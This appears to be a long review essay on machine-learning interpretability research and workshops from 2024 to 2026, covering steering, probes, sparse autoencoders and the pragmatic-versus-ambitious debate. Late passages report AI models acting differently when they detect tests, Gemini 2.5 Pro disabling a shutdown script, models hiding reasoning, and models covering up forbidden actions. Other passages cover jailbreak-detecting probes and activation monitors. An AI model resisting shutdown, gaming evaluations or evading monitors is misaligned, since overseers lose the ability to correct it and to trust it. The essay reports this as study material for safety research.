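Suppose that adding a vector a to ℓ makes the model more likely to write about animals. This multiplies the odds of "dog" against "parrot" by

exp(a · (g(dog) − g(parrot)))

If a represents only the concept "animal", it should not favour "dog" over "parrot", so this factor has to be 1 and a · g(dog) = a · g(parrot). Every animal word must have the same product with a, and with a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a product of zero.

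From this, Park and colleagues proved that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to both the difference between "mammal" and "animal" and the difference between "bird" and "mammal". For example, the vectors could be (2, 0) for animal, (2, 1) for mammal and (2, −1) for bird. The differences are then (0, 1) and (0, −2), both at right angles to (2, 0). They also showed that the members of a natural category form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

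Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and tested it on others. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words, and the averages were close to these predictions. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the pattern disappeared. They told the audience in Vienna that the predictions held across the full WordNet hierarchy.

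Other researchers soon questioned whether the shapes were meaningful. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, they ran the prize-winners' code on other lists of words. Joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, also gave right angles. Five lists of random words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also gave right angles and formed a simplex.

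The critics attributed this to the number of dimensions. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions has an average of zero and a variance of 1/d. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the dot product is typically about 0.02 in size, and the vectors are almost at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the results about right angles and shapes are "trivially true" in such spaces.

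This explanation is incomplete. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were random and unrelated, the "animal" vector would not be at right angles to the difference between them, because that difference contains the "animal" vector. The experiment with nonsense words is a stronger objection, since it produced the same pattern without any real hierarchy. But it doesn't undermine the test on held-out words, which the shuffled vectors failed. Park and colleagues had good evidence that the model has a vector for "animal", and much weaker evidence that right angles encode the hierarchy.

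The objections did not end interest in the paper by Park and colleagues, and ICLR accepted a longer version for an oral presentation in 2025. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) calls the hierarchical geometry "real and robust" but explains it differently. Words for related things tend to appear near one another in text, and this is enough to produce a hierarchy even in word2vec, a much older way of turning words into vectors. The vectors vary most along directions that separate broad groups, and less along directions that separate narrower ones. The same pattern appears in large language models, and it doesn't require exact right angles.

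The original method also can't handle a name that the model splits into several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes learning a map from the activations for "Babe Ruth" in an earlier layer to those for "baseball player" in a later one. It separates this from the harder question of whether changing one concept inside a model also changes the related concepts consistently.

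## Workshops on intervening in models and on practical use, 2024–2026

On 15 December 2024, less than five months after the mechanistic workshop in Vienna, NeurIPS hosted two interpretability workshops in Vancouver without "mechanistic" in their titles. The organizers of Foundation Model Interventions (MINT) wanted to change how models behave, while those of Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future wanted to keep readable models in the discussion. Neel Nanda spoke at Interpretable AI about the evidence for sparse autoencoders, then joined MINT's panel. In July 2025, an ICML workshop called Actionable Interpretability was about how interpretability research could be useful outside the field.

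### Control and readable models at NeurIPS 2024

MINT dealt with foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. According to NeurIPS's *Foundation Model Interventions*, the organizers hoped to reduce harmful and biased output by intervening directly on a model's activations or on a limited part of its weights. Researchers at MINT intervened to change a model's behaviour, whereas those at the mechanistic workshop had mostly done so to test an explanation.

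That goal doesn't always require an explanation. MINT's call for papers also asked for efficient ways to fine-tune models (train them further on new examples), which developers can do without knowing how a model works. Of the 33 posters on the schedule NeurIPS published, six had "steering" in their titles, but one of those was about combining varied prompts.

In *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński and colleagues (2024) changed the activations of MOMENT, a model for measurements taken over time. This made the model add a regular cycle to a constant signal.

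The opening speaker, Atticus Geiger, argued in *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up* (2024) that sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool at the time, neglect the theory of causation that a mechanistic explanation needs. Researchers train these autoencoders on activations from a model running normally. Geiger wanted to learn from activations recorded after an intervention as well.

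The organizers of the Interpretable AI Workshop followed Rudin in arguing that, because post-hoc explanations may be wrong, it is "essential to design inherently interpretable models". They put mechanistic interpretability at the opposite end of a spectrum from such models, among methods for networks that never become fully interpretable. They also asked whether the law should ever require interpretable models.

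Rudin and Caruana gave the first two talks, then joined a panel with David Bau, who had opened the mechanistic workshop in Vienna, and Victor Veitch, who had shared its first prize. Caruana's talk was titled *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*. The reference to tabular data suggests a limit of the approach, since language models process text that isn't arranged in tables.

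### How steering works

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to change the text in a chosen way. Suppose a researcher wants a model to mention baseball, and one layer has just two activations (all numbers in this example are invented).

1. Find a direction. The researcher runs the model on texts about baseball and on other texts, and averages the activations for each group. If the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), the steering direction is the difference, v = (2, 1).
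2. Add it. The researcher asks the model for a poem. At each token, a program replaces the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If h is (1, 0) and α is 0.5, the new activations are (2, 0.5), and the later layers continue from there.
3. Measure the change. The researcher checks whether baseball appears in the poem, and whether it is still a poem.

The last check matters because steering can degrade a model's output. At α = 20, the activations would be (41, 20), far outside the model's normal range, and the text might become repetitive.

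This way of finding a direction is called difference in means. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher instead looks for a feature that someone has labelled "baseball" and sets its strength to α. If the feature's current strength is z and its direction is d, the result is

h_new = h + (α − z)d

This also adds a direction to the activations. The difference is that the autoencoder found d without any labelled examples of baseball.

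In a MINT paper, Harry Mayne and colleagues found that an autoencoder often can't be used to interpret a steering direction from another method. One reason is that an autoencoder can't represent less of a concept. For example, the autoencoder from the previous section has directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The steering direction (0.5, −0.87) means "less of concept 2". The encoder computes 0.5, −1 and 0.5 and replaces the negative number with zero, so the result represents a little of concept 1 and a little of concept 3.

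### AxBench: steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering a model works better than prompting it when a user wants, for example, a poem about baseball.

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from existing labels for autoencoder features in two Google models, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. For steering, they used some instructions to choose the steering strength and others to score the result.

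A language model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings a, b and c:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for fluent answers that ignore baseball or incoherent answers about it.

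| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained component | 0.741 |
| LoRA | A small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one direction | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The strength of one feature | 0.165 |

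Prompting did best overall, and its lead was larger on the bigger model, which probably follows instructions better. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference in means was among the best, with an AUC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for the autoencoders. Using labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept greatly improved the autoencoders' detection but not their steering.

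The results are worse for sparse autoencoders than for interpretability as a whole. LoReFT, the best of the trained methods, is a form of fine-tuning that grew out of findings about how models represent concepts. ReFT-r1, which AxBench introduced, came fairly close to LoRA. Prompting also had an advantage, because Google trained these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the poem, but it matters more to a company that needs a model to keep behaving in a certain way while users try to talk it out of its instructions, which AxBench did not test.

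In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later defended the autoencoders. They suspected that many features had poor labels. Language models had produced those labels, so Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags that people had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

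On several forums, the features they selected steered Gemma-2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen described steering with features as "controlled damage" and thought it more useful for checking what a feature represents than for running a product.

Their result corrects the claim that autoencoder features can't steer models, but their task was easier. Prompting scores rose too, which suggests that tags such as "baseball" are simpler to write about than the original labels. They also selected features that matched some tag well, whereas Wu and colleagues chose the concepts before testing the methods. Someone who needs to control a particular behaviour can't switch to another because its feature works better.

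### Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025

ICML hosted the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. In their ICML abstract, the seven organizers wrote that findings about models' internals had "rarely influenced real-world AI development". In the call for papers, they asked for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, benchmarks of practical impact, and new model designs based on interpretability findings. They also invited arguments that actionability should not be a goal.

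Many submissions did not meet the organizers' own standard. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 21.8% of them, at least one reviewer explicitly complained that the work was not actionable enough. Since one complaint was sufficient, the reviewers as a group may have thought better of some of these papers. But researchers had chosen to send all the submissions to a workshop on practical use, so the share would probably be higher for interpretability research in general.

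The workshop had more than 80 posters, according to the list kept by the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability. Three of them show how mixed the evidence was:

- Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to flag conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the conversations, at roughly a millionth of the computing cost.
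- Kyle O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for refusal in a small Microsoft model. It resisted jailbreaks better, but did worse on tests that had nothing to do with refusal.
- Aaron Mueller and 22 others presented MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic methods. On the task of finding where a model stores a particular variable, autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons.

The probes are the clearest success. They need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, and McKenzie and colleagues compared them with what a company would otherwise use. O'Brien's team included Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, who had led the experiments on apartment prices. In both studies, a method that should have helped had a drawback that only a further test revealed.

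Been Kim gave the first invited talk and distinguished "interpretability" from "controllability". Kim used "interpretability" for bringing people knowledge that a machine may have but no person does, and "controllability" for bringing the machine's representations closer to what people understand. Controllability in this sense includes most work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

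Researchers who want to control a model can measure how its output changes, as Wu and colleagues did, while those who want to learn from a model have to find out whether people know something new afterwards. That usually requires experts. Eric Wong's talk later that day, for example, drew on work with two astronomers and three medical specialists. By this standard, Caruana's pneumonia model belongs with learning from machines, since doctors read it to find out what was in their data.

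The day ended with a panel, for which ICML listed Fazl Barez, Naomi Saphra, Samuel Marks and Kyle Lo. Someone asked how to convince researchers in other fields that interpretability is useful. One panelist answered that there was no need to convince anyone, and that people who saw no value in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs, the chips used to train large models. The audience applauded, though all the panelists then conceded that the matter was more complicated. The applause suggests that a fair number of people at this workshop on usefulness resented having to prove that interpretability is useful.

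### A scale for usefulness

Orgad and colleagues turned the workshop's theme into a position paper for ICML 2026. Its twelve authors include all seven organizers, two panelists and two invited speakers, so it is best read as the organizers' own argument.

They call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the finding. They rate research on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works.

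Lisa Schut, Kim and others extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and used them to teach grandmasters. Teaching the concepts is a specific action, and they tested whether the grandmasters got better at solving positions that used them.

Pedro Ferreira and colleagues presented a second study at the 2025 workshop, on false explanations written by language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. The reward model has no information about how the language model reached an answer, so the language model may learn to write explanations that sound good but are false. Ferreira and colleagues proposed giving the reward model evidence of what had caused the answer, so that it could give false explanations lower scores.

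Orgad and colleagues list this study as concrete but not validated. That seems harsh, because Ferreira and colleagues tested the idea in controlled settings and got fewer misleading explanations. The rating makes more sense if validation requires a benefit outside interpretability, such as a user making a better decision because the explanation is true. But a reviewer could reasonably rate the study higher, and Orgad and colleagues give no rule for deciding.

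Research can also score low on both dimensions and still be valuable. Orgad and colleagues put the work on the name circuit in GPT-2 small in this group, because it included no recommended action but gave later researchers something to build on. They give no example of research that is validated but vague, which is unsurprising because researchers must specify an action before they can test it.

### What stands in the way

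Orgad and colleagues blame incentives first. A conference may accept a paper for a new method with no application, while reviewers dismiss an application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on a benchmark that everyone accepts. Interpretability has few such benchmarks, so researchers can't easily tell whether they are making progress. Marius Mosbach, another of the organizers, found in 2024 that papers on language processing cite interpretability research mostly for its ideas. Few of the citations credited it with a change to a model's training or design.

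The methods cause problems too. Many studies of language models look only at the next token, although users read whole answers, and many of these studies never compare their method with a simpler one. To use the methods, engineers outside the field also need specialized software and a good knowledge of a model's internals. Most methods require access to the weights, which companies rarely release for their most powerful models, the ones that worry safety researchers most.

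To encourage better evidence, Orgad and colleagues propose different tests for different uses. When the aim is to change a model's output, they recommend four. Applied to the refusal feature that O'Brien and colleagues strengthened, the tests would ask:

- Does it prevent more harmful answers than a good prompt or a little fine-tuning?
- Does changing the feature alter refusals in the way the explanation predicts?
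- Does the result hold for other models and other kinds of request?
- Do the model's other abilities stay the same?

The refusal feature fails the last test. AxBench applied the first test, and Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers who skip it are "grading on a curve", because they compare interpretability methods only with one another.

Tests of methods meant to help users are closer to those Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. Researchers should measure whether people understand the explanation and do their task better with it, and whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly. Regulators need to know whether a method makes supervision less burdensome than a blunt measure such as pausing a model's deployment.

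### Objections to the standard

David Bau objected that nobody can predict which research will turn out to be useful, so curiosity should guide it. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want a yardstick, not an entry requirement, and that exploratory research remains necessary. This answers the objection in principle, but they also ask the field to reward actionable work. Because places at conferences are limited, some exploratory papers will lose theirs to applied ones if reviewers follow that advice.

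Other critics accept that research should be useful but count only its contribution to safety. Some of them regard better performance as a harm because it speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance, but they don't answer the objection about harm. That objection applies to one of their own examples of success, in which they credit research on induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, a language-model architecture. The same research had influenced H3, the architecture that set off the 2023 dispute over publishing.

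The definition is also hard to apply, because it counts only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. A team that fixes a model after studying its activations might have found the same fix by trial and error. Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning help, but they measure whether a method works better, not whether the finding led to the decision.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that interpretability has a special role in alignment, because behavioural tests alone can't establish what a model is trying to achieve. This is plausible for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. But they acknowledge that proving a model has no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public. For now, their argument supports using interpretability alongside other tests, but doesn't show that interpretability can provide the assurance they want.

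Sceptics doubt that the field can meet the standard, and Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives. Some newer evidence is stronger. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them.

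That use is concrete and was compared against alternatives, so it would score well on both dimensions. Anthropic could do it because it has Claude's weights, which outside auditors usually lack. Companies have also shifted their priorities toward practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this shift in Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar one at Anthropic.

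### The 2026 edition

The same seven organizers held the second edition outside ICML and NeurIPS, at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in San Francisco on 9 October 2026. On the website of the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026), they asked for concrete improvements in alignment, robustness and real-world applications, and for work on why these are hard to achieve. By then one organizer, Tal Haklay, had left university research for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

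In spring 2026, Byron Wallace, who had spoken about healthcare at the workshop's first edition, taught a course at Northeastern University that was also called *Actionable Interpretability*. Its reading list includes recent work on bias inside medical language models, as well as earlier work such as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on apartment prices and Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes.

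## Full explanation or practical use: the 2025 and 2026 mechanistic workshops

By late 2025, some of the researchers who had built up mechanistic interpretability no longer believed in its original goal. On 1 December, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from reverse-engineering networks and toward solving specific safety problems. Nanda was also an organizer of the second mechanistic interpretability workshop, which met in San Diego six days later (NeurIPS, 2025). David Bau replied to the announcement in a short talk there.

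The 2025 workshop was open to both views. In an update from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), the organizers invited any paper that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. A simple probe fits this wording better than it fits the 2024 definition, which was about reverse engineering. The speakers included Been Kim, Chris Olah, who gave *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025) remotely, and Sarah Schwettmann, who gave *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025).

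### What each side wants

The ambitious aim is a complete account of a network's computation, one that would hold for every input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe it as reading a network the way people read a computer program. The name circuit in GPT-2 small, by comparison, covers one kind of sentence.

Explaining nearly everything in a model could be very valuable for safety, because researchers could argue that too little remained unexplained to hide a plan to deceive people. Nanda once hoped for this, partly because of the small transformer that added numbers with trigonometry. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda no longer saw a realistic way to achieve it, and compared a guarantee that a model won't deceive people to a promise that a particular person will never betray you. Nanda still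 gave interpretability a high chance of being "a medium big deal".

Nanda and colleagues propose starting from a problem instead. Researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models to track progress toward that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and design a new method only if those fail. Nanda and colleagues call this "method minimalism".

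Their main example comes from Anthropic. On the company's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The team did this without explaining the rest of the network. The 8% figure is imprecise because the subtraction solved only part of the problem and may have changed other behaviour too.

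In another example, while working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind read its written reasoning, without looking inside the model, and suspected that it couldn't reconcile finishing the problems with shutting down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

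A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such sentences but miss lies that a model tells without announcing them. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep checking for ways a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal. They also recommend limiting open-ended exploration to a few weeks at a time, after which researchers should show that their findings help with some measurable task. Using an explanation to make a correct prediction counts as such a task, so the rule is less strict than it sounds.

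By these standards, much of the work at the first workshop would need special justification. Nanda and colleagues don't think researchers are likely to learn something useful from models as small as GPT-2 small, and four of the five papers honoured in Vienna relied mainly on small models. They concede that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they don't mind what people call it.

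### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of features, but nobody knew how accurate they needed to be. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose a task that people outside interpretability care about: recognizing prompts in which the user wants something harmful.

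A linear probe gives each prompt a score from the model's activations h:

score = w · h + b

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. A sparse probe uses the autoencoder's features instead, and only k of them:

score = Σ w_i f_i + b, summed over the k chosen features

Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts. Because it uses so few features, it should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

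They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful requests harmless. The scores below are AUCs for Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Prompts like the training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
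|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear, on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations | about 0.998 | about 0.95 |
| Sparse, about 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse |
| Sparse, one feature | much worse than the linear probe | worse than the linear probe |

The autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but matters on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half of the gap between the sparse and linear probes. The sparse probe did well on familiar prompts and generalized poorly, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. They were unsure why. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned those concepts badly. They later doubted that even a perfect autoencoder should have let the sparse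 probe beat the linear one.

The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmful prompts were all instructions and only the harmless data contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the final comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the probe's score partly depends on what the autoencoders revealed.

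Simpler methods might have found the same fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could spot such accidental patterns and poor-quality data about as well without autoencoders. They also compared probes across many datasets, and report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat the alternatives, even in difficult conditions. The exceptions were mostly datasets with many wrong labels, and perhaps ones with few examples. But an Anthropic team found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting attempts to misuse biology.

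Linear probes also need so little compute that they can run on every conversation. They work against jailbreaks because a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful, even when it doesn't refuse. Nanda warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that attackers had not had much chance to try to fool the probes. A score of 0.999 on jailbreaks written to defeat refusals may fall once people write prompts to defeat the probe.

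Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority and suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They kept autoencoders as a tool for exploration, where the evidence for them is better. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and had several teams look for it. A team that used a sparse autoencoder won. The teams could not train a probe for the goal because they did not know what it was.

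These results are evidence against autoencoders more than against the aim of fully explaining a network, since a complete explanation could still exist. But many researchers had hoped that autoencoders would supply the vocabulary for that explanation, a list of the concepts a model really uses, and Smith and colleagues now doubted that such a list exists.

### Curiosity and the case for full understanding

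Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replies to Nanda with a story about glass. In Bau's telling, craftsmen on Murano in Venice were grinding fine glass into spectacles by 1600, a practical use that changed many lives. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to improve the telescope. He showed Venice's senators that it could pick out ships long before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

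Bau sees a similar opportunity in AI, which gives people a second example of intelligence, and one they can take apart. Researchers can now use experiments to study what thinking or belief is. Bau's lab also works on detecting when a model's output conceals information the model contains, and on helping people learn from AI. Bau considers the last of these the most important and thinks researchers do too little of it.

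The story shows that work with no practical aim can lead to important discoveries. It is little evidence of how many researchers should do such work, because stories like this leave out the curious people who found nothing. One reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long worked on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text.

With that revision, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Jupiter's moons were evidence on whether everything circles the Earth, so Galileo was testing an explanation, as Nanda and colleagues recommend. They would still ask how the discovery helped with a problem as urgent as AI safety. They accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but they argue that many researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They disagree among themselves about how much of it there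 should be.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and a full explanation to using a proper debugger. A full explanation would also help with future models, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

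Gao's evidence was a set of much smaller circuits. The name circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values from the whole training text, which is a slightly stricter test than the one used for the name circuit.

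Gao acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because the team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones. This is closer to Rudin's advice to build interpretable models than to reverse engineering. Gao thought the techniques could probably be extended to existing models, and hoped they might one day produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

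Gao also argued that ambitious work does have a way to measure progress. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. But researchers who adopt stricter tests will often get less impressive results, so Gao wanted the field to reward rigour more.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that anyone could reach its goal, because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. Backup components, like those in the name circuit, make this difficult in practice as well as in theory. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. The objection is strong against a guarantee of safety but weaker against Gao's research, most of which the commenter wanted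 to continue.

Another commenter pointed out a limit of the pragmatic approach. If a company trains a model until a probe stops flagging an unwanted behaviour, the model may keep the behaviour in a form the probe can't detect. A deeper explanation might let the company correct the cause.

### Seoul, and a return to neurons

The third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was held at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote that they had designed it to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches" and to present new methods. Its call for papers covered applications and evaluations as well as theory, so authors could submit work of either kind.

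That autumn, Cammarata gave the ambitious side a new argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, contending that researchers gave up too early on reading individual neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had studied the first circuits with Olah, and they had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the usual explanation for such neurons, and researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features mixed together in them.

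Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network in those studies. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. With newer design features, but the same network size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict a mixture of cars and unrelated things.

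In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of language-model neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function and another 7% have two related ones (counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately). Some functions that seem unrelated have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

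The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the whole argument a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the argument with more systematic tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

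In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) later tested neurons on the kind of practical task that autoencoders had done badly on. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without using labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

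A list of readable neurons would still be incomplete without an account of how they work together. Turner and colleagues, writing from Anthropic in August 2026, studied this problem in a one-layer language model. Features that never appear together in real text can still have a strong connection between them, making the model appear to have a function that it doesn't. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues want to identify and remove such connections, leaving only the useful ones. They attribute the problem to superposition, so researchers still disagree about why networks are hard to read.

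### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it, too, had changed course. For years it had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. Lindsey said that over the previous year the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, but still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

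One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such incidents, investigators need evidence of what the model was representing when it acted.

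One way to get such evidence is to translate activations into words. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6, and it also has a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The lens relies on an average over many positions in a text, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they described the finding as preliminary.

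Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. But people still have to check these tools' output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training a natural language autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations but not, explicitly, faithful descriptions. They used other methods to check their main findings. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model's output may include fabricated thoughts. Rudin made a similar complaint about post-hoc explanations in 2018.

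Anthropic's decision is good evidence that the company needs answers sooner than a complete account could provide them. It is weaker evidence that a complete account is impossible, because Anthropic would need to monitor current models just as urgently if the slower research were going well. Nanda and colleagues did not rule out success either. But both teams now put most of their effort elsewhere, so fewer people are working on a complete account, and it will be harder to tell whether slow progress reflects the difficulty of the problem or the smaller number of researchers.

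## Who organized, spoke at and attended the workshops

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have led the recent argument over priorities, but most organizers of the recent workshops came from universities. People from companies held nine of the 15 organizing places at the first three meetings in this table, but only four of the 25 at the next three.

| Meeting | Organizers and affiliations at the time | University | Company | Nonprofit or independent |
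|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI, ICML 2016 | Kim (Allen Institute for AI); Malioutov, Varshney (IBM) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Symposium, NIPS 2017 | Caruana, Simard\* (Microsoft); Herlands\* (Carnegie Mellon); Wilson\* (Cornell); Yosinski\* (Uber) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| WHI, ICML 2020 | Bhatt (Partnership on AI, Cambridge); Dhurandhar\*, Varshney\*, Wei\* (IBM); Kim\* (Google); Weller (Cambridge, Alan Turing Institute); Xiang (Partnership on AI) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
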